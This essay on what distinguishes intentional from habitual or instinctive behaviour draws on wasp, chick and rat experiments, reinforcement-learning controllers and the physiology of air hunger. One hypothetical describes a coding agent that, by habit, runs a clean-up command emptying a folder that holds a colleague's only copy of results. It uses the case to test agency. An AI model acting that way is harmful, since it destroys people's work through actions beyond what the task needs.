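The other classic case is a digger wasp that stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her young. She drags a cricket to the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a short way off during the inspection. He did this forty times, and each time the wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks thoughtful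 until someone interferes with it.

In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story back to the original observations and found that the wasps had behaved much less uniformly than in the story. Fabre had tried the same experiment on another colony, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Later observers also saw wasps break out of the cycle. Writers on the mind kept citing the forty inspections but left out the exceptions, and so came to describe the cycle as endless.

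Keijzer's finding means the wasp is no longer a good example of an animal that could never do otherwise. It doesn't show that she thinks about her burrow, since a simple response may also weaken with repetition. Repetition was a doubtful sign of mindlessness in any case, because whatever moved the cricket might also have got into the burrow, and checking again could be sensible.

### Why "unlearned" is the wrong test

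People often contrast instinct with learning. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this contrast in a 1953 critique of Lorenz, who regarded a movement as innate if an animal performed it after growing up in isolation. Lehrman objected that an isolated animal still has experiences that could shape its behaviour. A chick that has never seen another chick peck has still spent three weeks inside an egg. Lehrman cited the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who watched embryos through the shell and saw the heartbeat rocking the head up and down long before hatching. Kuo may have overestimated the heartbeat's role in the development of pecking, but someone satisfied with calling pecking "innate" would not have looked for such an influence.

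Lehrman's objection was about how behaviour develops, but it also matters for what controls behaviour afterwards. Even if we know that a goose inherited her egg-rolling, we don't know whether she would stop once she had no use for eggs. A learned response could also continue after the animal had no use for its result. So a test for intentional behaviour has to examine what the behaviour depends on now, whatever its origin.

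### A belief and a desire, tested separately

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a test for intentional behaviour that they proposed in 1990. They start from Davidson's idea that someone acts on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, then ask what each would lead an animal to do in an experiment.

The belief criterion is that the behaviour must depend on what the animal has learned about the action's effect. Suppose a rat presses a lever for sugar, and the experimenter then changes the setup so that sugar comes only when the rat does not press. If the rat was pressing because it believed that pressing produces sugar, it should eventually stop. The desire criterion is that the behaviour must also depend on how much the animal values that effect. If the rat stops liking sugar, it should press less, even when pressing still produces sugar.

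An animal's behaviour has to meet both criteria to count as intentional. An animal that is sensitive to what follows an action, but not to the value of that outcome, might only be repeating whatever was rewarded before. And an animal could lose interest in a lever because it had come to dislike the smell of the sugar nearby, without any idea that pressing the lever produces sugar.

### Chicks that chased their food away

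Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, ran an extreme test of the belief criterion. He trained forty young chicks to eat from a cup, then put them, hungry, in a runway where the cup moved whenever they did. For twenty of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far.

Suppose the cup is 10 centimetres ahead. If the chick walks 10 centimetres towards it, the cup moves 20 centimetres in the same direction, and the gap doubles. If the chick walks 10 centimetres away, the cup follows for 20 centimetres and reaches the chick. So the only way to reach the food was to walk away from it. For the other twenty chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

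Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute per trial to reach the cup. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half everything the chick could see moved with it.

| What moved | Success when it moved twice as far as the chick | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup and everything in view | 22% | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

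When Hershberger switched the machinery off at the end, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks were hungry enough and could walk well enough to get food from a stationary cup. In the reversed runway, most of them had run after the cup. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, that behaviour is a reason to doubt that a chick ordinarily approaches food because it believes that approaching will bring the food within reach.

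Hershberger instead thought that a chick intends to see the cup get larger, and that its legs automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see, much as a torpedo corrects its course. When the runway reversed the effect of each step, every correction increased the error. On this reading, the chick can choose what to approach but not how to move. Both readings imply that the chick doesn't choose to walk forward because of what walking forward does. They differ over whether using feedback to steer towards something is enough to count as having an intention.

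One chick, No. 3, did much better than the rest of its group, failing on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped with its head high, looking over the cup at glittering tape on the wall. When the tape was straight ahead, it lowered its head and ate. If it looked down too soon, it chased the cup away as the others did, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. Hershberger thought it had learned a fixed pattern of steps and used the tape as a signal to stop. But it might instead have learned that sidestepping gets food. To tell these apart, someone would have had to make the chick averse to the food and see whether it still sidestepped.

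### Allen and Bekoff's objection, and the reply

The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff thought that Heyes and Dickinson were asking too much of one kind of experiment. Part of their objection was that the conditions were unnatural. Bekoff and Allen (1997), in *Cognitive Ethology*, explain that ethologists prefer to study animals in conditions close to those in which their abilities evolved. Chicks' ancestors never encountered food that moved away twice as fast as they approached it, so a chick's failure to cope with such food may reveal little about how chicks pursue ordinary food.

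They also borrowed the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that nobody can test a hypothesis without relying on other assumptions. When an animal doesn't behave as a belief would predict, an observer can conclude either that it lacks the belief or that some assumption about what it perceived or wanted was wrong. The chicks reached the food on roughly 30% of trials, so they might still have believed that approaching food would get them food, just as an angler still believes that casting a line can catch fish after many empty casts.

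Heyes and Dickinson studied a pigeon that had begun pecking at a small visual signal that reliably came before food. They then arranged for any peck at the signal to cancel the food. Without food, the signal lost its attraction and the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then began to follow the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking, which cancelled the food. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and they report that the pattern often continues indefinitely.

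This is a good reply. No peck earned food, and the food the bird earned by not pecking started the pecking again. If occasional success were sustaining a belief that pecking works, the bird should have pecked more after pecks that earned food. Something similar happened to Hershberger's chicks when only the cup moved. They first learned to walk to a strip of tape marking where they and the cup would meet. As they improved, they started turning towards the cup too early, and lost it.

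Heyes and Dickinson responded to Quine's point by saying that they had never promised a single decisive experiment, and they gave an example of how one could lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose hungry rats learn to work for sugar solution, and an experimenter then makes them thirsty, expecting their interest in the solution to change. Their behaviour changes only if they have already consumed sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats weren't acting intentionally. But Heyes and Dickinson thought it was a greater danger to be too cautious about ruling out intention. People readily see intentions even in sunflowers, and an explanation that no result could overturn isn't worth much.

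The answer to the complaint that such tests are unnatural also applies to trained networks. Evolution fits an animal's behaviour to the conditions it lives in, so even a blind response will look rational there. The difference between intentional and instinctive behaviour appears only when an act stops producing its usual result. An observer who stayed within natural conditions would never see a goose complete the egg-rolling movement after the egg had been taken away.

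This justifies using strange tests, but some failures in them are more informative than others. A person wearing goggles that swap left and right also reaches the wrong way at first, even though she knows what she wants. People adapt after wearing them for days, whereas each chick spent less than 100 minutes in the reversed runway. The experiment shows that walking towards food is hard to unlearn, but it is weaker evidence about whether a chick has beliefs about the effects of its other actions.

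Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, raises a more general worry about definitions by comparing the study of minds with early chemistry. If chemists had defined gold by its colour and hardness before they understood atoms, they would have prejudged which samples were really gold. Allen uses "intentionality" in the philosophers' sense of being about something, and recommends treating theories of it as starting points that experiments can revise. Research on the desire criterion has roughly followed this approach.

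### Making the food worthless

Psychologists test whether an animal values an outcome by making the outcome worthless to the animal and checking whether the behaviour that used to produce it drops off at once. This method is called outcome devaluation. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson published the first experiment to show the effect by making the food cause illness, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005).

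- Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
- Some rats then received injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, paired with eating the pellets. After several pairings they ate fewer of them. Other rats also had pellets and illness, but at separate times.
- Finally, all the rats had access to the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The rats that had come to associate the pellets with illness pressed the lever less than the others. Withholding the pellets in the last step matters because a rat that got a nasty pellet for pressing could learn from that alone that pressing now has bad results. Since nothing bad had ever happened at the lever, to press less a rat had to combine two things it had learned on different occasions, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

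In later experiments, however, rats that had been ill only once after eating the sugar kept pressing as before unless they had tasted sugar again in the meantime. Balleine and colleagues explain that the illness creates a hidden aversion, which the rat discovers only when it next tastes the sugar and finds it disgusting. Until then, it values sugar as much as before. Similarly, a person who was ill after eating prawns may happily order them again, then find when they arrive that she can't bear to eat them.

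In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) uses this rat to argue that animals can act for a purpose without being able to think about their reasons. He argues that if pressing depended only on an association between the lever and sugar, the rat's aversion to sugar should have reduced pressing from the start. The rat keeps pressing because it still wants the sugar, even though it is already averse to it.

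The conclusion seems right, but the rat's continued pressing doesn't support it. In Butterfill's simplified version, the rat stops after the lever has delivered sugar and the rat has found it repellent. A rat acting only from habit would do the same. Better evidence comes from rats that tasted sugar again before being tested with a lever that delivered none. They pressed less, although pressing had never brought them anything unpleasant.

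In the 1990s, however, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that devaluation could work without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depends on how close an action is to the food. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and gave them one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution. Eight rats had the injection straight afterwards, and the other eight had it six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar.

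In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight away did less of the second action than the others did, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but not the second. Balleine and colleagues think that actions just before the food respond to a process like the one Pavlov studied in dogs, in which signs of food attract an animal directly, while earlier actions depend on the value that the animal has learned from experience. If so, a sequence that takes a rat a couple of seconds can involve two kinds of control, and a fall in the last action before eating is weaker evidence of a purpose than a fall in an earlier one.

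### Habits fail the test too

In 1982 Adams reported that the result depends on how much the rats have practised. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the pellets became unpleasant, but rats that had made 500 went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. After enough repetition, the sight of the lever seems to trigger pressing whether or not the rat still likes the pellets.

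Learned behaviour is not always more intentional than instinct. Rats do not inherit a response to levers, so the rat's habit is clearly learned, but it still fails the desire criterion, just as the goose's pull fails the belief criterion.

An animal acting from habit can still expect a result. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, describes a kind of control between a bare reflex and a true goal, in which a situation triggers an action that comes with an expected result. A driver who brakes automatically at a red light would be alarmed if the car didn't slow down, but she didn't choose braking by comparing where the car was with where she wanted it and looking for a way to get it there. In goal-driven action, on Castelfranchi's account, the goal comes first and the search for an action follows. The driver has to go back to choosing her actions this way if an ambulance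 comes up behind her with its siren on. Surprise at failure is therefore poor evidence of an intention by itself, because a habit that includes an expectation can also produce surprise.

Psychologists have had trouble showing that long practice makes people less sensitive to an outcome's value. In a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, volunteers pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. After one day of training they pressed less for that snack, but after three days they didn't. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which more training did not reduce people's sensitivity. Four laboratories later ran a joint study, with a plan registered in advance, and found no overall effect either.

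Adults may need more than a few days of pressing a button to form a habit, or people in a laboratory may think too hard about what they are doing. Time pressure also seems to affect whether a habit shows. In a 2019 experiment, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had volunteers practise matching keys to symbols for days, then changed some of the matches. They often pressed the old key when they had to answer almost immediately, but pressed the new one when they had a little longer. So someone with a strong habit can still pass a devaluation test if they have time to override the habit.

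### The same test on a machine

Dung matches the model-free control of one key-fetching robot with habitual control in animals, and the model-based control of the other with goal-directed control. Dung treats devaluation as a way to detect this difference by observing behaviour.

Suppose two robots, one with a model-free controller and one with a model-based controller, can each press a lever, which yields a pellet worth 10, or leave it alone, which is worth 0. After plenty of training, the model-free controller stores a value of 10 for pressing. The model-based controller stores that pressing yields a pellet and, separately, that a pellet is worth 10. Both robots press. We then take each robot to another room, where it learns that a pellet is now worth −5. When we bring them back, the model-based controller looks up what pressing yields and scores pressing at −5. The model-free controller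 still stores 10 for pressing, because it hasn't pressed the lever since the pellet's value changed.

If the lever keeps delivering pellets, the model-free controller can correct its stored value for pressing by trial and error. Suppose it moves that value halfway towards each new result. After the first bad pellet, the value becomes 10 + 0.5 × (−5 − 10) = 2.5. This is still above 0, so the controller presses again.

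| Stage | Model-free score for pressing | Model-based score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 10 | 10 |
| Pellet now worth −5, no press yet | 10 | −5 |
| After one press | 2.5 | −5 |
| After two presses | −1.25 | −5 |

After two presses both robots leave the lever alone, and nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour. Psychologists therefore withhold the pellets. If each press brings nothing, the model-free robot's score falls from 10 to 5, then to 2.5 and so on. The score approaches 0 but never goes below it, so the robot keeps pressing.

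Like the rats that had to taste the sugar again, the model-based robot stops only because it came across a pellet in the other room and changed the stored value. If the pellets had become worth −5 without the robot finding out, it would have kept pressing. A robot that fails the test may therefore have a good model but an out-of-date value, so the experimenter has to make sure that it has had the chance to learn the new value.

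A controller can also pass the test for desire and fail the test for belief. Some controllers store a summary of what each action eventually leads to, without the steps in between. Engineers call this a successor representation. Suppose the lever opens a hatch with a pellet on the shelf behind it, so the summary for pressing is "one pellet". If the value of a pellet drops to −5, this controller stops pressing at once, because it multiplies the summary by the new value. But suppose pellets are still good, and we place the robot at the open hatch and show it that the shelf is now empty. A controller with a step-by-step model would predict that pressing no longer yields a pellet. The one with the summary would press again, because what it learned at the hatch didn't change the summary stored for the lever. A devaluation test alone would miss this failure, which is a reason to keep both of Heyes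 and Dickinson's criteria.

Passing a devaluation test can also be misleading. If the engineers displayed a pellet's current worth on a screen throughout training and kept changing it, a network could learn to press whenever the number was positive. It would then pass a devaluation test that used the screen, even though it might represent nothing about pellets. The test must use a change that training never covered, for the same reason that the goose's egg had to vanish.

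### Whether training is more like evolution or like learning

People who call a network's behaviour instinctive are often comparing its training to evolution. A deployed network already has its weights set, as a gosling hatches with its responses more or less ready. In the ordinary set-up, the network never receives the reward that shaped it, just as an animal never observes the number of its descendants. Training also starts from random weights, so it has to produce even the basic ability to recognise shapes or words, much of which an animal inherits.

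In other ways, training looks more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and the genes they pass on influence how a brain grows without fixing each connection. A training program changes a network's connections according to what that network has just done. The error in Q-learning is the gap between the result the system predicted and the one it got, and psychologists use a similar error to explain conditioning in rats. Training also gives a language model information about the plots of novels and the names of software libraries, which no animal could inherit.

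Evolution and learning both shape animals, but training may be the only process that shapes a network, so it does not correspond neatly to either one. Even if it did, that would not settle whether a network acts on purpose. If training is like learning, it may still produce habits, as the rats with 500 presses show. If it is like evolution, it may still produce a capacity to act on purpose, since the rat's ability to connect a lever with a pellet and a pellet with nausea presumably evolved.

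Whether a frozen network's behaviour is instinctive depends on what its weights do, not merely on the fact that they no longer change. The weights might contain a response, such as pressing whenever there is a lever, or a procedure that works out what pressing would lead to and compares that with the alternatives. A fixed procedure can still produce new results, just as a pocket calculator can add numbers that nobody has entered before.

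A frozen language model can also learn from its context, the text it is working from. The model tested by Mirtaheri and colleagues learned from its past attempts in this way. This resembles learning within a lifetime, though what the model learns may last only as long as the document.

Learning from context can also produce habits. For example, a coding agent might have run the same clean-up command after each of ten tasks, with the record of all ten in its context. It then reads in a log that one of the folders the command empties now holds a colleague's only copy of some results. If the agent runs the command again because the preceding text makes that likely, it has picked up something like the rat's habit. If it instead stops using the command and clears the other folders by hand, it has responded to the changed value of the outcome, with no change to its weights.

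One such trial wouldn't be conclusive, because training may have given the agent a ready-made response to anything that looks like a warning. It would help to also run the reverse test, in which the agent reads in the log that a command it has been avoiding is now safe and useful. An agent that acts on the value of outcomes should then start using the command.

### Degrees of agency

The evidence from animals makes it hard to divide creatures into intentional and instinctive ones. The same rat can press a lever with an aim in its first week of training and from habit later, and two actions in the same short sequence can depend on the food in different ways. Most intentional acts also have automatic parts. In Castelfranchi's example, someone opens a door intentionally but doesn't separately intend each step or bend of the fingers.

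Dung accounts for this kind of variety by placing systems on five dimensions of agency. The most demanding dimension is intentionality, which includes his conditions for acting for reasons.

| Dimension | A little of it | A lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably seeks some states or avoids others, as bacteria do | Works out the value of actions from their outcomes |
| Autonomy | Starts acting without anyone setting it off | Also depends more on what it has learned than on what it began with |
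| Efficacy | Acts in a virtual world, or under human supervision | Changes the physical world without help |
| Planning | Has learned that some steps pay off only later | Keeps to coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has some of the abilities needed for acting for reasons | Has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and reject them |

Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness isn't an agent, because the other four dimensions describe ways of pursuing goals. The minimum he requires is low, and he borrows it from Dennett's intentional stance. The other four dimensions can vary independently. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only by moving her eyes has very little efficacy, but may score as highly as anyone on the other dimensions.

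On this scheme, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A rat and a coding agent can't be ranked against each other, because the rat looks for food without instructions while the coding agent waits for a request, but the coding agent can probably keep to a longer plan. Dung gave no efficacy to language models that only produce text. An agent with tools is different because its commands change files directly.

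A profile like this describes a system better than a yes or no does, and it lets researchers identify which ability is missing. It is less useful for judging a particular act. If a coding agent deletes a colleague's file, five scores for the agent as a whole won't show whether it did so on purpose. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria address that question more directly, because they concern whether this behaviour depends on what the agent has learned about its effect and on the value of that effect. The answer can still be a matter of degree. After the food is devalued, rats often press the lever less but don't stop, and the remaining presses may come partly from habit and partly from a weaker desire for the food.

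## Whether needing to escape a problem requires representing it

Heyes and Dickinson's criteria for intentional behaviour concern what an animal expects from an action and how much it values the result. They suit a rat pressing a lever for sugar. It is harder to apply them to a swimmer who has stayed under too long and is fighting her way to the surface. She wants something badly, but it isn't obvious that anything in her represents what is wrong. Three claims produce the difficulty:

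- Anyone who wants to escape something must represent it.
- People can be short of oxygen without representing oxygen.
- People who are short of oxygen and struggling to breathe want to escape the shortage.

Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true. The claim about wanting fits the view that goals are internal states, since that view requires a state that represents the outcome. The claim that people needn't represent oxygen seems safe, because people gasped for breath long before chemists discovered oxygen in the 1770s, and babies do so now. It would also be strange to deny that the swimmer wants to escape her predicament.

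A person can need to escape a problem, such as a shortage of oxygen, without representing it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors saw patients with dangerously low oxygen who hardly felt breathless. *The pathophysiology of ‘happy’ hypoxemia in COVID-19* explains that breathlessness generally occurs when the demand for ventilation is out of proportion to the patient's ability to respond. A patient who can still move air easily may therefore feel little breathlessness, but needs treatment as urgently as one who is gasping. It is harder to say what wanting to escape requires.

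### Five things that "representing the problem" could mean

Someone who says that the swimmer represents her problem might mean any of these:

- She has the concept of oxygen and judges that she is running short of it.
- Something in her body detects the shortage itself.
- Something in her body detects a condition that usually accompanies the shortage, such as a rise in carbon dioxide.
- She registers that something is badly wrong, but not what it is.
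- She feels impelled to do a particular thing, such as breathe in, without any information about why.

Detecting a lack of oxygen, judging that oxygen is low and feeling an impulse to breathe in don't always occur together. A doctor who reads her own oxygen level from a clip on her finger may judge that it is low and feel nothing. A newborn has no concept of oxygen, but its body responds when it isn't getting enough air. Detection alone isn't representation in the sense used so far. The impulse to breathe in may represent an action without representing any problem.

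### What the urge to breathe responds to

Air hunger is the urge to breathe that develops during a long breath-hold (Banzett, Lansing and Binks, *Air hunger*, 2021). *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* distinguishes it from the effort of breathing and from tightness in the chest, which have different triggers. A jogger may notice the effort without minding it, but air hunger is hard to ignore.

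When people hold their breath, their bodies go on using oxygen and producing carbon dioxide, which makes the blood more acidic. Virginia Tech's textbook chapter *Dyspnea* explains that sensors called chemoreceptors detect these changes and the brainstem responds by increasing the drive to breathe. People are usually unaware of this drive. Once it reaches a critical level, a signal seems to pass to other parts of the brain, and the person feels air hunger.

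In the 1960s, physiologists thought air hunger arose when the brain detected that the breathing muscles were doing less work than it had signalled them to do. Researchers at Harvard and in Australia later tested this on themselves. They still felt air hunger when their carbon dioxide rose, even with their muscles completely paralysed, so the feeling doesn't depend on a failed attempt to breathe.

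The urge to breathe follows carbon dioxide and acidity more closely than oxygen. Santus, Radovanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Acute dyspnea in the emergency department*, report that low oxygen can also cause air hunger in healthy people, although it takes a much larger change in oxygen than in carbon dioxide. Even a mild shortage of oxygen slightly strengthens the air hunger that carbon dioxide produces. The common claim that nobody can feel a lack of oxygen is therefore too strong, though people probably make it because oxygen has the weaker effect.

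Moosavi, Golestanian and colleagues (2003), in *Hypoxic and hypercapnic drives to breathe generate equivalent levels of air hunger*, found that low oxygen and high carbon dioxide produced equal air hunger in volunteers when both raised the drive to breathe by the same amount. This is consistent with the clinical finding, since oxygen has to change more to raise the drive that far. It also suggests that the strength of air hunger depends on the drive to breathe, whichever gas raises it, so people couldn't tell from the strength of the feeling whether their oxygen was low or their carbon dioxide was high.

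The best-known oxygen sensors are the carotid bodies, two small organs beside the arteries of the neck. Dempsey (2023) attributes as much as 35–40% of the normal drive to breathe to their steady activity, partly because it makes the brain more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Low oxygen also acts on other sites, including the brainstem, kidneys and spinal cord. In experiments on awake animals, these sites accounted for 40–50% of the increase in breathing when oxygen stayed low. Oxygen sensing also makes climbers breathe harder at high altitude. The extra breathing lowers their carbon dioxide, so carbon dioxide can't be the cause.

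People can be short of oxygen without representing it, if representing it means having the concept of oxygen, but their bodies do detect low oxygen. It is less clear whether air hunger is *about* oxygen, since carbon dioxide usually has more effect on when it occurs.

The end of a breath-hold makes this harder to settle. The first big breath brings great relief but, according to the Virginia Tech chapter, doesn't return carbon dioxide to normal. The relief probably comes from receptors in the airways that respond when the lungs expand. Air hunger depends on the balance between signals that increase the drive to breathe and signals that reduce it, and that balance can shift well before carbon dioxide in the blood returns to normal.

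### Panic without the usual machinery of fear

The amygdala is a brain region that helps produce fear of outside threats. A rare disease destroyed much of this region in a woman known as SM, and she had not felt terror since adolescence, even when someone held her up at knifepoint. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes how the neuropsychologist Justin Feinstein and his colleagues had SM and two other women with similar damage take one breath of air rich in carbon dioxide.

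All three panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. They described the experience as panic and said it was completely new to them. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on mice had suggested that the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide and produces the fear.

The women had shown no fear before the test, whereas many of the healthy participants had begun to sweat. The women presumably knew roughly what they had agreed to, so they could think about what was coming without fearing it. Once the carbon dioxide took effect, it could alarm them even if they had never learned to fear it. This is good evidence that people can be alarmed by a condition of their own body without being able to recognise a threat in advance.

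Only three of the 12 healthy participants panicked, although they breathed the same air as the patients. So people can detect a rise in carbon dioxide without registering it as a catastrophe. The researchers suggest that a healthy amygdala may normally suppress panic. This is still uncertain, because there were only three patients and their brains had had many years to adapt to the damage.

### Commands from the body

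The philosopher Colin Klein rejects the claim that wanting to escape something requires representing it. Bain's (2017) *Review of Klein, Colin. What the Body Commands* explains Klein's view that a pain is a command to protect part of the body, such as a command to keep weight off a sprained ankle. Klein also counts hunger, thirst, itch and the urge to breathe as commands. On this view, the swimmer's air hunger is the command "Breathe!", which doesn't refer to oxygen, carbon dioxide or any other possible problem. She can obey or resist the command, but it can't be true or false.

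Klein argues that commands suit the purpose of such sensations, which he thinks evolved to make us act. He thinks information doesn't motivate people by itself. If two people are carrying a wardrobe and one needs the other to let go, "Drop your end!" works better than a description of the problem.

The view also explains why the urge to breathe seems to lie between a reflex, which leaves us no choice, and an ordinary desire, which we are free not to act on. Klein thinks sensations like hunger leave us some choice about when and how to act, but not about whether to. The swimmer can hold out a little longer and can breathe through her mouth or her nose, but she can't put off breathing indefinitely.

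However, the command can't be all that guides her. If she simply obeyed "Breathe!" under water, she would drown. She also has to know that there is air above her and that she can reach it by swimming up. Klein can accept this, since the command can set her aim while she relies on her beliefs to work out how to achieve it. She would then represent what she must do and how to do it, but not what is wrong.

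Klein also has to explain why anyone obeys the body's commands. He compares the body to a state whose citizens accept its authority. Bain objects that accepting the body's authority explains very little if it only means tending to obey, and may not apply to babies and animals if it means treating the commands as reasons. The objection is particularly strong for breathing, because newborn babies breathe without accepting any authority.

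Another difficulty is that air hunger can mislead people. Anxiety increases the drive to breathe, which can cause air hunger and, in turn, more anxiety. The Virginia Tech chapter reports that people with apparently normal lungs and hearts can suffer badly from this cycle. On Klein's view, their air hunger is useless but not mistaken. But if a doctor tells such a patient that she is getting plenty of air, she seems to learn that things were not as they felt. Klein could reply that her mistake lay in the belief she formed when she felt air hunger. To decide between these explanations, we would need some reason to think that the feeling itself describes the body.

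### Descriptions of the body

Kononova (2025), in *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives*, compares theories of sensations such as pain, thirst, hunger and breathlessness. These sensations are felt in the body, are usually pleasant or unpleasant, and motivate the person to do something that helps keep the body in working order. Philosophers such as Brendan Ritchie and Peter Carruthers support the descriptive theory, which holds that these sensations represent departures from the body's normal state. On this theory, thirst represents a lack of fluid, and breathlessness might represent a lack of oxygen.

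Defenders of this theory can reject the claim that a breathless person may have no representation of oxygen, because she may represent it without having the concept, as a baby can recognise a face without knowing what a face is. Kononova adds that the system must contain a standard to compare the body with, just as someone who knows how fast a car is going must also know the limit to tell whether it is speeding.

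The physiology suggests a better candidate than oxygen for what air hunger represents. Banzett and colleagues describe air hunger as alerting us to a failure to maintain gas exchange, the movement of oxygen into the blood and carbon dioxide out of it. A big breath after a long breath-hold begins to correct this failure, so the relief it brings is roughly accurate. If air hunger represented high carbon dioxide instead, that relief would be an error, because carbon dioxide is still high. On the gas-exchange account, the swimmer represents her problem, that she isn't getting enough air, and she can do this without knowing anything about oxygen.

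A representation must also be able to be wrong, and air hunger apparently can be. Cooling a patient's face with a fan moderately reduces air hunger, although the patient may be no better ventilated. This isn't decisive, because a defender of Klein could say that the fan only makes the command less urgent. But the descriptive account has the advantage of explaining why people treat air hunger as evidence about their bodies.

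Critics of the descriptive theory point out that many pains occur without any damage, and argue that a system for representing damage would produce fewer such errors. Kononova thinks these objections fail. She notes that a sensation such as itch can be worth having even if it is usually a false alarm, because an unnecessary scratch does little harm. Klein also uses fire alarms, to show that motivating people can matter more than informing them. But a fire alarm is an awkward example of a pure command, because we call it false when there is no fire.

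Kononova thinks the descriptive theory fails for a different reason: it doesn't explain why the sensations motivate anyone. The doctor who reads her oxygen level from the clip on her finger gets accurate information without any urge to breathe. The swimmer wants air without having to consider whether more of it would be desirable. If her air hunger only described her condition, something else would have to motivate her, and the theory would not have explained why she wants to escape.

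### Both at once, or in layers

The philosopher Ruth Millikan described simple signals that both convey a fact and direct an action. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both that food is here and that the chicks should come and eat. A chick can respond without combining a belief with a separate desire.

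If air hunger is a signal of this kind, it means something like "too little air, so breathe". Like the descriptive theory, this view implies that the struggling swimmer represents her problem. It also explains why she can act on the information without a separate desire, which the descriptive theory couldn't do.

Kononova argues that the combined theory nevertheless has the problems of both simple theories without combining their strengths. She thinks the mistake in all three theories is the assumption that these sensations have a single layer of content, and she proposes a more complex account.

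Some of the medical evidence she collects seems to support layers. After brain surgery, one patient said the painful water in a test felt less intense than before the operation, but he took his hand out sooner. People with depersonalisation, a condition in which they feel unreal, say they are indifferent to hunger and thirst but still manage to look after themselves. If a sensation were one signal that both described and directed, we might expect both functions to weaken together. Millikan could reply that different parts of the brain receive the same signal and that damage affects some of them more than others.

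Kononova also follows the philosopher Richard Hall in distinguishing urges from desires. On Hall's view, desires belong to the part of the mind that holds beliefs, while the systems behind bodily sensations produce urges directly. People with obsessive–compulsive disorder may feel compelled to fold their socks in a particular way while thinking it pointless. A diver competing to hold her breath has an urge to breathe and a desire not to. The distinction lets us question whether everyone who struggles to breathe *wants* to escape a shortage of air, since some of the struggling may come from an urge the person would rather not have.

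This can't be the whole answer, because most people who are struggling to breathe do want air. But someone can want to escape something without representing it as what it is. A shopkeeper may want to avoid a tax inspector because she thinks of him as the man who keeps asking awkward questions, without knowing that he is a tax inspector. Similarly, the swimmer can want to escape a shortage of oxygen because she represents it as not getting enough air.

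The claim that wanting to escape something requires representing it is true only in a weak form. The agent must represent what to get away from, what to reach or what to do, but it needn't identify the cause of the harm.

### Woodlice in dry air

Some animals escape harmful conditions without meeting even that requirement. Woodlice lose water easily and can die in dry air. In the 1930s, the British zoologist D. L. Gunn studied how they respond to humidity. In dry air they walk more and faster, and in damp air they slow down and often stop. As a result, they collect in damp places without having to steer towards them.

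Suppose a woodlouse walks up and down a corridor that is 20 centimetres long, half of it dry and half damp. It covers 4 centimetres a minute in the dry half and 1 centimetre a minute in the damp half. Crossing the dry half takes 2.5 minutes and crossing the damp half takes 10. The woodlouse therefore spends 10 of every 12.5 minutes, or 80% of its time, in the damp half, even though it never chooses a direction.

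A woodlouse needs moisture, and something in it responds to humidity or to losing water, but the response changes only how fast it walks. On this account, nothing in the woodlouse represents a damp place or the idea that walking leads to one, even though someone watching might say that it was trying to get out of the dry air. It would hurry about in the same way in a box that was dry everywhere. If we built a corridor in which walking faster made the air drier, we would expect the woodlouse to walk faster still, much as Hershberger's chicks chased their food away.

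If we called the response a command to move, we would also have to say that a thermostat commands the boiler. Klein's own account is stricter, because it requires some flexibility about when and how to act. The swimmer can head for the surface, an air pocket or a friend's spare mouthpiece, depending on which she thinks she can reach. The woodlouse has one response, which gets it to damp places because of how those places are arranged around it.

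### Learning what hunger calls for

Rats can have a need, feel the drive that goes with it and know how to get what would satisfy it, yet not try to get it. In an experiment that Balleine published in 1992, rats that weren't hungry learned to press a lever for a new kind of food pellet. He then made them hungry and gave them the lever again, this time without pellets.

Hunger made the rats press the lever more only if they had previously eaten the pellets while hungry. Rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing after they had been fed, unless they had already eaten the pellets when full. Dickinson and Balleine called this incentive learning, in which an animal has to eat a food in a particular state to learn how much the food is worth to it in that state. Similarly, the rats that had been ill had to taste sugar again before they worked less for it.

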